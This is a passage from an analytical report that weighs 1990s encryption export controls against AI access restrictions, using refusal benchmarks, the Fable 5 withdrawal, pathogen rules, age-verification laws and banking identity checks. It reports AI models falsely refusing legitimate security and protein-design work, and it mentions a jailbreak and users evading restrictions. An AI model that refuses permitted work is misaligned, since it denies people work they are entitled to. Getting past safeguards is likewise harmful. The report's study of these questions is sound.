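| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²⁴ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA showed that the 40-bit figure was realistic. He took up a public challenge to decrypt an order that an invented customer had sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he tried roughly 800,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days, after a little more than half the possibilities. The following January, an MIT student did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer costing $83,000.

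Many outsiders had assumed that the NSA could easily break any encryption it allowed out of the country. Doligez pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he did. A student could now break encryption that was weak enough for an intelligence agency to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a key for DES, the 56-bit standard, in 56 hours.

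### How the controls ended

In 1996, the National Research Council recommended that US policy promote the widespread use of cryptography and that the government relax export controls gradually but not abolish them. It judged that wide use was inevitable in the long run, because controls can slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

The National Research Council also warned that the policy discouraged Americans from using a tool they needed.

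Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for adding "recovery" features. These give a third party, such as an employer or an investigator with a warrant, a second way to obtain the key. The 56-bit concession was due to last two years.

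The rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and a program that used it, but the rules would have required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in February 1995, and in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Committees in both houses of Congress reported encryption bills the same year, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on them.

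The administration acted first, announcing a simpler policy in September 1999 and putting it into force on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and licences that let officials examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Software companies stopped shipping export browsers with weak encryption. The lawsuits, the bills and pressure from industry all pushed for looser controls, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

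### Who got weak encryption

The law never limited what encryption Americans could use at home, but many got weak encryption anyway. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in the United States that normally used 128-bit keys with American servers. Its free download had only export-grade encryption because foreigners could reach it. The download was more convenient, and the National Research Council reports that far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped one of its operating systems worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council's committee expected many would not.

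American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so many settled for a single product that would pass export review. Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting both versions for years was expensive. The FBI, which favoured limits on encryption, told the committee that the controls may well have slowed sales of encryption products inside the United States.

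Some careful users who wanted strong encryption couldn't get permission in time. One American company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called approval a formality, but more than a year later it was still waiting. In another case, burglars broke into a multinational's customer-support offices in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because the site belonged to a Chinese company.

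Official statistics left out much of this burden. National security officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. But companies often held back products after hearing in preliminary talks that they would not be approved, and the official processing times did not include those talks. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. Some companies complained to the committee only in confidence, because they feared open criticism would hurt their next application. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with a high exit rate, e, and the same caution applies to any AI access programme that publishes only its approval rate.

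The government made exceptions for users it trusted, an early form of verified access. Banks and American-controlled firms abroad could generally get licences for stronger products. Later, an export browser could switch to 128-bit encryption when it connected to a bank whose server held a special certificate, and in 1999 online merchants, insurers and healthcare organisations became eligible too. These exceptions protected many of the transactions that thieves most wanted to read, but not messages between private citizens or the trade secrets of a small foreign manufacturer.

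Hostile users with a strong reason to hide could get around the controls in several ways. The major powers designed their own ciphers. Others could download PGP, buy a foreign product or copy American software illegally, and the committee noted that the most important intelligence targets were the least likely to respect copyright. An American company could also legally sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it.

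Each of these routes took some effort. A separate encryption program was less convenient than one built into familiar software, and both people in a conversation had to use it. The controls therefore mainly separated people who cared enough to take the trouble from people who used whatever came with their computer. A human rights group could install PGP as easily as a smuggler could, but a careless smuggler might never think to do so.

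Zimmermann's line describes only part of the effect. As an invented example, suppose that all popular software would have had strong encryption without the controls. With them, 10 percent of hostile users and 5 percent of careful ones seek it out, and the rest accept the weak default. Then r is 10 percent and e is 95 percent, so the number of hostile users per careful user among people with strong encryption doubles (0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2). Outlaws do become more common among those who have privacy, but the agencies can also read the messages of 90 percent of their targets, which they would consider a large gain. The 95 percent of careful users with weak encryption are harmed, because criminals and foreign spies can now read their messages too.

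### Counting the foreign products

Critics of the controls tried to show that r was high by counting the foreign alternatives. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a database that a security company had kept since 1993. Its researchers posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than the database held in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES.

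Part of that increase may reflect better searching. Five of Mexico's six products, for example, were new to the survey but not necessarily new to the market. The project also got some of its money from Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls.

Seventeen years later, governments were considering whether to require "backdoors", deliberate weaknesses that would let investigators read encrypted data. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count to show how easily people could avoid backdoors. They gathered about 600 products from suggestions by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and found more through Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were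 free and 34 percent were open source.

Schneier and colleagues conclude that a backdoor law would mostly affect innocent people, because clever criminals would switch to a foreign product. They concede that it would catch criminals who were too ignorant or too lazy to switch, but expect the police to catch them anyway through their other mistakes. That may often be true of criminals under investigation, but the argument is less convincing for an intelligence agency, which may have no other source of information about a careless official in a distant country.

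Both surveys are good evidence that alternatives existed, and both teams describe their totals as incomplete. But a count of products does not show how many people used them. Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed export controls had done nothing to reduce availability. The survey couldn't show that, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls, or how many more people would have had strong encryption through American software.

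Studies also disagree about the quality of foreign encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues obtained several and judged them comparable to American ones on average. The National Research Council had earlier examined brochures and manuals for a few foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another product suggested that someone named Bill might use "billbum". The Council added that American products were not necessarily any better, so neither switching to a foreign product nor keeping an American one guaranteed security.

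Foreign suppliers gained customers because of the controls. A government advisory group, whose account Hoffman and colleagues reprint, described how the German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, though encryption itself brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. Like Hugging Face, the banks found a substitute, so they do not add to e. The controls hurt the American companies that lost the banks' business, and also the US government, which learned much less about foreign products than about those that went through its export reviews.

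### The damage that came later

Export-grade encryption outlived the rules that created it. Web servers and browsers begin each connection by agreeing on a method of encryption, and software written in the 1990s offered the weak methods as options. After 2000, many servers kept these options so that old programs could still connect. This seemed harmless because up-to-date browsers never requested the weak methods, but in 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to exploit them.

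The first attack, FREAK, became public in March 2015. The export rules had limited message keys to 40 bits and the keys used to exchange them to 512 bits. A 512-bit exchange key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can find it by factoring a large number instead of trying every possibility. FREAK exploited a bug that made some browsers accept a 512-bit key they had not requested. Scans at the time found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered such keys.

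Logjam, announced two months later, attacked Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a secret. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker between the browser and the server could alter their opening messages so that the server used the export version while the browser believed it was using the normal one. In March 2015, the team found that 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the calculation needed to break the export version depended only on a large prime number that many servers shared. Two primes covered 92 percent of the vulnerable sites, partly because one of them was built into many versions of the widely used Apache server software. After a week of preparation for each prime, the team could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

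The DROWN attack followed in March 2016. It relied on SSLv2, a 1990s encryption protocol whose export version used 40-bit secrets. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) recorded about 1,000 modern, properly encrypted connections to a server. They then sent the server some 40,000 probes in the old protocol and used its replies to decrypt one of the recorded connections. The calculation took less than eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. Only 17 percent of web servers still accepted SSLv2 directly, but 33 percent were vulnerable because many shared a key with another machine, such as a mail server, that accepted it.

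In 1996 two cryptographers wrote that the weaknesses of SSLv2 would stop mattering once servers stopped accepting the protocol. When Aviram and colleagues quoted that prediction twenty years later, six million servers still accepted SSLv2. Operators had no strong reason to remove the old code, since doing so risked losing a few customers with very old software and brought no visible benefit.

The shares measure vulnerability, not actual attacks. Researchers found all three weaknesses, and the DROWN team had no reason to think that anyone had exploited theirs before the announcement. Operators and programmers also share some of the blame, because they left obsolete options in place for fifteen years. Repairs came fairly quickly once the danger was known, and by 2019 only about 1 percent of servers were vulnerable to DROWN. Still, the weaknesses endangered people who had never used an export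 version of any product, and estimates of the controls' harm made in the 1990s could not have included that risk.

### What officials may have gained

Senior intelligence officials who defended the export controls told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept messages would inevitably decline, and that they wanted to delay this. The controls could therefore succeed even if a determined adversary could download PGP. Their success depended on how many intelligence targets used weak encryption, or none, for longer than they otherwise would have.

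The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of cryptography to a "nontrivial" extent. American products made up more than half of world information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. Large corporate customers were unlikely to rely on a free program that no established company supported. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* likewise describes users who want encryption that is "easy to use and maintain" and built into the applications they already have.

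Even campaigners against the controls thought they had an effect. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption", which is close to what officials hoped to achieve.

Judging by Netscape's products, the export controls delayed strong default encryption in browsers abroad by roughly four years. By February 1996 Netscape was selling Americans a browser that normally used 128-bit keys. Most foreign users did not get the same protection until 2000, except when connecting to approved sites such as banks.

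It is hard to say how often the controls gave an agency a message it would otherwise have missed. Supporters pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was unencrypted. But few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal, and the National Research Council thought that the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible. Later evidence supports the lack of interest as an explanation, since most web pages were still sent unencrypted well into the 2010s, long after the rules had changed.

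There is no public count of the targets who used weak products because of the controls, the attacks and crimes that the resulting intelligence prevented, or the business secrets stolen because encryption was weak or missing. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market even to within a factor of 100. Most of its members had seen classified material, which gives some weight to their view that the delay was real, but they did not publish a figure for its length or value. The evidence supports a delay of several years in what ordinary software offered, but does not show whether the benefits of the delay outweighed its harms.

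### How far the comparison with AI goes

Open-weight models, like encryption software, are easy to copy. The National Research Council observed that one program taken abroad could be the source of unlimited perfect copies, and so can a model's weights once they are published. Chinese developers now serve customers whose requests American safety filters block, much as Brokat served German banks. In both cases the US government has less influence over the foreign product than it had over the American one it replaced.

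The largest open-weight models cost far more to run than encryption did. Encryption added almost nothing to the price of a chip or a program, and anyone with a copy could use it fully on an ordinary computer. A copy of one of these models is of little use without dozens of specialised processors. The committee noted that governments can control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as conventional weapons, while software crosses borders unnoticed. Chip controls therefore have a better chance of working than the controls on encryption programs did, although they do little about models small enough to run on a laptop.

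Knowledge was also enough to recreate an encryption program. In the 1990s the State Department let people export a book by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code, but not a disk with the same code on it. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. Knowledge alone isn't enough to recreate a leading AI model, because someone who has read every published paper on how to train one still needs the data, the processors and the money.

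The encryption case has no real counterpart to hosted AI models. Once Netscape had shipped a browser, it could not see what a customer did with it or take it back. An AI provider can see how customers use a hosted model and can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models for everyone after the June 2026 order. The nearest equivalents to hosted models are the EncroChat and ANOM phone services, where one operator carried all the traffic. Studies of encryption products therefore apply more to open-weight models than to hosted ones.

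AI restrictions are also easier for users to notice than the export controls were. A 40-bit browser displayed a message that the connection was secure, so its users had no reason to look for anything better. When a model refuses a request, the user knows at once and can complain, apply for verified access or try another model. Careful users may therefore switch more readily than they did in the 1990s, but so may hostile users who would have been content with a weak default.

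A good cipher stays useful for decades, while AI models go out of date within months. Anyone who obtained 128-bit encryption in the early 1990s had escaped the export controls permanently, because faster computers did not make the key practical to guess. Downloading an open-weight model today gets around restrictions only until better models appear. In cybersecurity, where attackers compete with defenders who keep improving, a restriction that leaves attackers six months behind can remain useful for as long as the gap lasts. But some dangers depend on an absolute level of skill, such as the ability to help make a known virus. In those cases an old model remains as dangerous as it was on release, so the situation is more like encryption.

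## Whether careful users leave or lose access

In the invented encryption example, the exit rate, e, was 95 percent because most people accept whatever protection their software comes with. Nobody has published a measured exit rate for an AI restriction. But researchers have counted how often models refuse legitimate requests, and have studied what people did when other kinds of restriction hindered them. Together, these findings give a rough range for e.

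A careful user who runs into a restriction can stop the work, carry on more slowly, move to another provider or evade the rule.

| Response | Does it add to e? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the work | Yes | The whole benefit, plus any protection the work gave other people |
| Works more slowly, by rewording requests, waiting for approval or using a weaker model | Only if the weaker model can't do the job | Time and some quality |
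| Moves to another provider | Yes for the first provider's customers, but not if an equally good substitute counts as access | Little for the user, but the first provider loses a customer |
| Evades the rule | No | The user keeps the model but is now a careless user, like the researchers who reach Claude through relay services |

### Refused security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 percent, counting vague answers as well as outright refusals. They refused no requests about reading logs, but 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious programs and 43.8 percent of those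 about hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it.

These percentages are out of date, because the three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) are from 2024. The triggers for the refusals are of more lasting interest. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students explained that they were authorised, and 11.6 percent of requests without that explanation. Removing the explanation from the same requests lowered their refusal rate to 13.7 percent.

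Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, since attackers often make such claims. A model can't check these claims, so there is good reason to give them no weight. Counting a claim against the user is worse than ignoring it, because it penalises honest people for explaining themselves. Verified access avoids the problem because the provider checks the user's credentials before the request arrives.

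Newer models are designed to block some legitimate security work. Anthropic describes penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as part of security professionals' daily work, but Fable 5 blocks both until the company has better ways to limit them to known users. Anthropic also sets the model's filters with a "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This blocks some work that the company means to allow. Its list of harmless uses includes responding to break-ins and taking malware apart to see how it works, but Hugging Face was refused in July while doing such work.

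Anthropic later loosened these filters. In a post for the software company Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic's estimate that programmers using Claude Code would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The newer model is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them.

### Refused biology work

The best recent measurements concern protein design. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set asked for the same task but named different targets: an ordinary human protein, a target from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and either a toxin or a target from a germ under the strictest controls. Each model was given every prompt five times, and three other models judged whether it had refused. Another 15 prompts openly asked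 for help with something harmful.

| Model | Refused: human protein | Refused: toxin or strictly controlled germ | Refused: openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

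Refusals in the human-protein column are false refusals. Two other Claude models refused about a third of these prompts, and every other model in the study refused 6 percent or less. Across the four Claude models, the false refusal rate was 10 percent for predicting a protein's structure and 84 percent for designing an enzyme, though the target was harmless in both cases.

Grok's results suggest that a model can refuse openly harmful requests without turning away many biologists. The test is easy, though, because a real hostile user would hide their purpose. The toxin prompts are harder to judge. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which might be the start of a treatment, so some refusals in that column may also be false.

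On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter with careful users than Opus 4.6, with little benefit. False refusals more than doubled, from 33.3 to 76.6 percent, while refusals of the toxin prompts couldn't rise because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed its release for other subjects by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent if diverted questions counted as failures, which means the filter caught roughly four in ten questions.

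An update in August cut these diversions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own tests. This mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as students and patients trying to understand a lab result. It did almost nothing for the specialists who most need the model, because the filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

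### From a refused prompt to a lost user

A refusal rate counts prompts, whereas e counts people, and the providers' own figures don't make it possible to convert one to the other. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would divert requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, but this figure combines false refusals with correct ones. The later reductions of 85 and 60 percent are relative to starting rates that the announcements don't give.

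Even an exact figure for the share of sessions that trigger the filter would not show what share of users encounter it. Suppose that each user has 20 sessions and that 5 percent of all sessions trigger the filter. If those sessions all come from the same specialists, as few as 5 percent of users encounter it. If they are spread randomly across users, each user has a 64 percent chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64).

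Most of those users probably don't leave. Some reword the request. In the competition data, dropping the claim of authorisation from requests that had included one cut the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Others accept an answer from the older, weaker model to which the filter diverts their requests. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the older model passed 17.6 percent of the tasks diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the two rates are only loosely comparable, but users whose requests are diverted evidently still have a useful tool to some degree.

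Users can also switch to another model. Most of the models in *RefusalBench* answered nearly all of the harmless prompts, so a biologist whose request Claude refused had more than a dozen alternatives, though not all were equally capable. Switching is harder for someone whose employer has approved only one provider. An automated process may have nobody watching who could reword a request or send it to another model. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of laboratory software, one refusal stops the whole chain.

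Refusal rates can also make e look too low. The rate can fall because the most frustrated users have given up on the model and stopped sending it requests. The official approval figures for encryption exports had the same flaw, since they left out companies that never applied.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

US rules on dangerous germs and toxins provide a much longer record of how careful specialists respond to a restriction. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group used forged letterhead to open an account with a germ supplier, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. Congress responded with controls on shipping certain germs and toxins, called "select agents". After anthrax sent through the mail killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that hold select agents now have to register, and the government checks everyone who will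 have access.

In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues examined the rules' effects by comparing research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, reports their figures for papers per million dollars of funding.

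| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the 1.5-fold increase for *Klebsiella* represents the general rise in research costs, something else made anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as expensive (5.7 ÷ 1.5 and 2.3 ÷ 1.5, calculated from unrounded figures).

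Scientists did not leave the field en masse. The number of papers per year rose, more institutions took part, and new researchers arrived, although many soon left. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. The scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived but sending samples had become slow and tedious. Most of the measured burden was slower and more expensive work.

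The study can't show how much of this the rules caused. Research money increased sharply in the same years, for the same reason that Congress tightened the rules. The money may have attracted enough newcomers to hide the departure of people who disliked the rules. It may also have paid for costlier work. Morse mentions the price of laboratory animals, experiments in high-security laboratories, and universities that charged more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The comparison with *Klebsiella* accounts for trends across biology, but not for a change in the type of anthrax research. The title of the article in The Scientist, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, therefore goes further than the data support.

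Some people did leave. More than one prominent scientist announced that they would give up select agents rather than comply with the rules, and critics suggested that many laboratories destroyed their collections of germs to avoid registering them. Neither claim comes with a count. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent had spent research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but a survey of people working in a field misses those who have quit. Morse also co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for the first rules.

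### Age checks on pornography sites

The closest measurement of users stopping, switching and evading comes from a very different field, age checks on pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in nearly all of these states instead of checking ages. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

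Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, all of them adults. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had just shut its site with devices in states where it was still open. By the second month, people had stopped spending about 21 percent of the time they used to spend on the restricted sites. Another 21 percent had moved to sites that ignored the law. The remaining 59 percent continued on the restricted sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

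This is fairly strong evidence of cause, because the laws took effect at different times in different states and the two groups of devices followed similar trends until Pornhub closed. The records include visits made through a VPN but don't indicate whether one was on, so the VPN share is an inference. The figures measure hours, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. The panel leaves out private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones.

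Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found the same pattern in Google searches. They compared each state that passed an age-verification law with a weighted mix of states without one. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for a non-complying site had risen by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent. Each percentage has a different baseline, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the number of people who stopped. Google also counts searches by the user's apparent location. A search made in Texas through a VPN server in another country is missing from the Texas total, so part of the 51 percent drop may come from people who carried on as before.

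These laws were supposed to let adults through, so the 21 percent is an estimate of e for legitimate users. Neither study measured the minors whom the laws were meant to stop, and Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect signs of how they responded. Adults under 25 used VPNs more than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might too, but computers in homes with children showed a larger drop in use than those in homes without. This evidence doesn't show whether the laws left a younger or an older audience.

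The results apply better to region blocks on AI models than to identity checks, because Pornhub gave adults in most of these states no chance to prove their age. People may also be less willing to evade an AI restriction than these results suggest. A Pornhub visitor who used a VPN risked almost nothing, but an engineer who hides a company account's location could lose the account and perhaps their job. Such people are more likely to switch models or stop. Switching may be harder for them, though, because a weaker model may be unable to do the same work, whereas one free video site is a close replacement for another.

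### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) says Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by late that evening.

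According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If it had already known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving US citizens, though its foreign customers would still have lost both models. A rule aimed at one group can therefore cut off everyone if the provider can't identify that group.

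Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. All careful users lost Fable 5 for those 19 days, but hostile users did too, so the withdrawal didn't select for anyone. It did keep careful people from doing some work and made them do other work less well.

That cost was probably modest for most users. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The jailbreak that prompted the order came from Amazon researchers, who had used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* adds that one group had matched Fable's performance by running several cheaper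 models together under more sophisticated control software. Skilled programmers of either type could have done the same, but an ordinary customer would have had trouble.

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has reported how many customers waited, went back to an older Claude model or moved to a competitor. Anthropic has data that would help answer this, such as how many Fable users were active on its other models during those 19 days and how many cancelled.

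The episode also had a lasting effect on careful users. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but conceded that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only ordinary defensive work. If so, the filter may have raised e slightly without depriving attackers of much. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

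### Suspensions after identity checks

A user can also comply with a check and still lose access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (30 October 2026) summarised complaints collected by the Russian news site Meduza. Holders of Russian passports reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after they submitted the identity documents it asked for. One was a programmer on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The programmer lost the account immediately after verifying, two days after paying for a subscription. Others described similar experiences in Georgia and Armenia.

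Anthropic has not publicly addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality caused the suspensions. Its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a reason for a ban. One user shared a message that gave "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking as the reason and described a staff review, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

The timing fits a rule against Russian passports, but it also fits other explanations. Anthropic asks only some users for identification, partly for security reasons, so it may already have had doubts about these accounts. A Russian living abroad might have used Claude during a visit home, where the service isn't available. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many Russian passport holders passed the same check and kept their accounts, but people whose accounts still work have no reason to post about it.

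If nationality was the cause, these users were careful, because they handed over a real document when others would have borrowed or bought one. Banks have similarly closed some charities' accounts because they looked risky on paper. Excluding users by nationality would also discourage other Russians abroad from using their own passports, which would raise the share of false identities among the remaining users.

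### How high the exit rate could be

For a filter on a general-purpose model, the available numbers suggest an exit rate, e, of roughly 1 to 13 percent of all careful users. The range combines two ways of spreading Fable 5's diverted sessions across users with the 21 percent who stopped in the age-verification study. If 21 percent of the users who meet the filter stop, e is about 1 percent when 5 percent of users ever meet it and about 13 percent when 64 percent do. Counting those who move to another provider doubles both figures.

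| Restriction | Exit rate if only stopping counts | Exit rate if moving elsewhere also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Age-verification laws, by time on restricted sites | 21% | 42% |
| Filter on a general-purpose model, all careful users (rough estimate) | 1–13% | 2–27% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, for 19 days | Unknown | 100% |
| Fable 5 for professional virology, August 2026 | Unknown | Close to 100% |

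The estimate is based on the behaviour of people who lost access to a website completely. Someone who triggers a filter usually still gets an answer from a weaker model, and may trigger it only once, so the figure for ordinary users is more likely to be near the bottom of the range. It could be higher for people who have only one approved provider and no time to look for another.

If a filter causes 1 percent of careful users to leave, it worsens the mix of users only if more than 99 percent of hostile users keep roughly equivalent capability. If 13 percent leave, that threshold falls to 87 percent. The result could be very different among virologists. If nearly all careful virologists lose Fable-level help and have no approved way to regain it, even a few hostile users with a jailbreak would make up most of those who still have it.

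## What identity checks have achieved in banking

Researchers have tested identity checks in finance by posing as suspicious customers, and their results provide some useful evidence about the retained-access rate, r. Banks have also been checking customers for decades, so much more is known about the results of their checks than about similar checks for AI models.

### How a check works and where it fails

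Banks check customers mainly to prevent money laundering, which is disguising the source of criminal money. In the United States, the rules go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added customer checks that banks had long resisted (Judge and Kashyap, 2024, *Anti-Money Laundering*). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body, sets standards that more than 180 countries have promised to follow.

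A know-your-customer check begins with a passport or similar document, which may be stolen or forged. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to find the "beneficial owner", the person who really controls it. A shell company, which has no real business, can hide that person. Some governments now keep registers of owners, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, point out that these registers require no proof. For example, the British register has listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

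The bank then rates each customer's risk and is supposed to look harder at the riskier ones. In 2021 the president of FATF complained that most banks and supervisors instead took a "tick-box approach", checking that forms were filled in correctly.

Once the account is open, the bank watches for unusual transactions and reports them to the government. Customers learn to stay below any threshold they know about, and Congress had to ban splitting up cash payments to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. US institutions filed just over 60,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap can't tell from the data how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from banks protecting themselves by reporting almost anything.

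### The shell-company experiment

The best evidence on whether firms follow these rules comes from *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. In 2010 and 2011 they emailed 3,773 firms that set up companies for customers, sending 7,466 emails across 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their business confidential. In each email, the consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

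The researchers varied the customer's apparent risk. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Those meant to suggest a corruption risk came from countries such as Uzbekistan and Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. Those meant to suggest a terrorism risk were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In another version of the email, a low-risk customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the customer's profile.

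About a quarter of the firms that replied asked for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and about another quarter refused the business. The other 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, including 22 percent of all the firms that replied, which asked for no identification at all.

The table gives the results outside the separate US sample, as shares of all emails sent.

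| Customer | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
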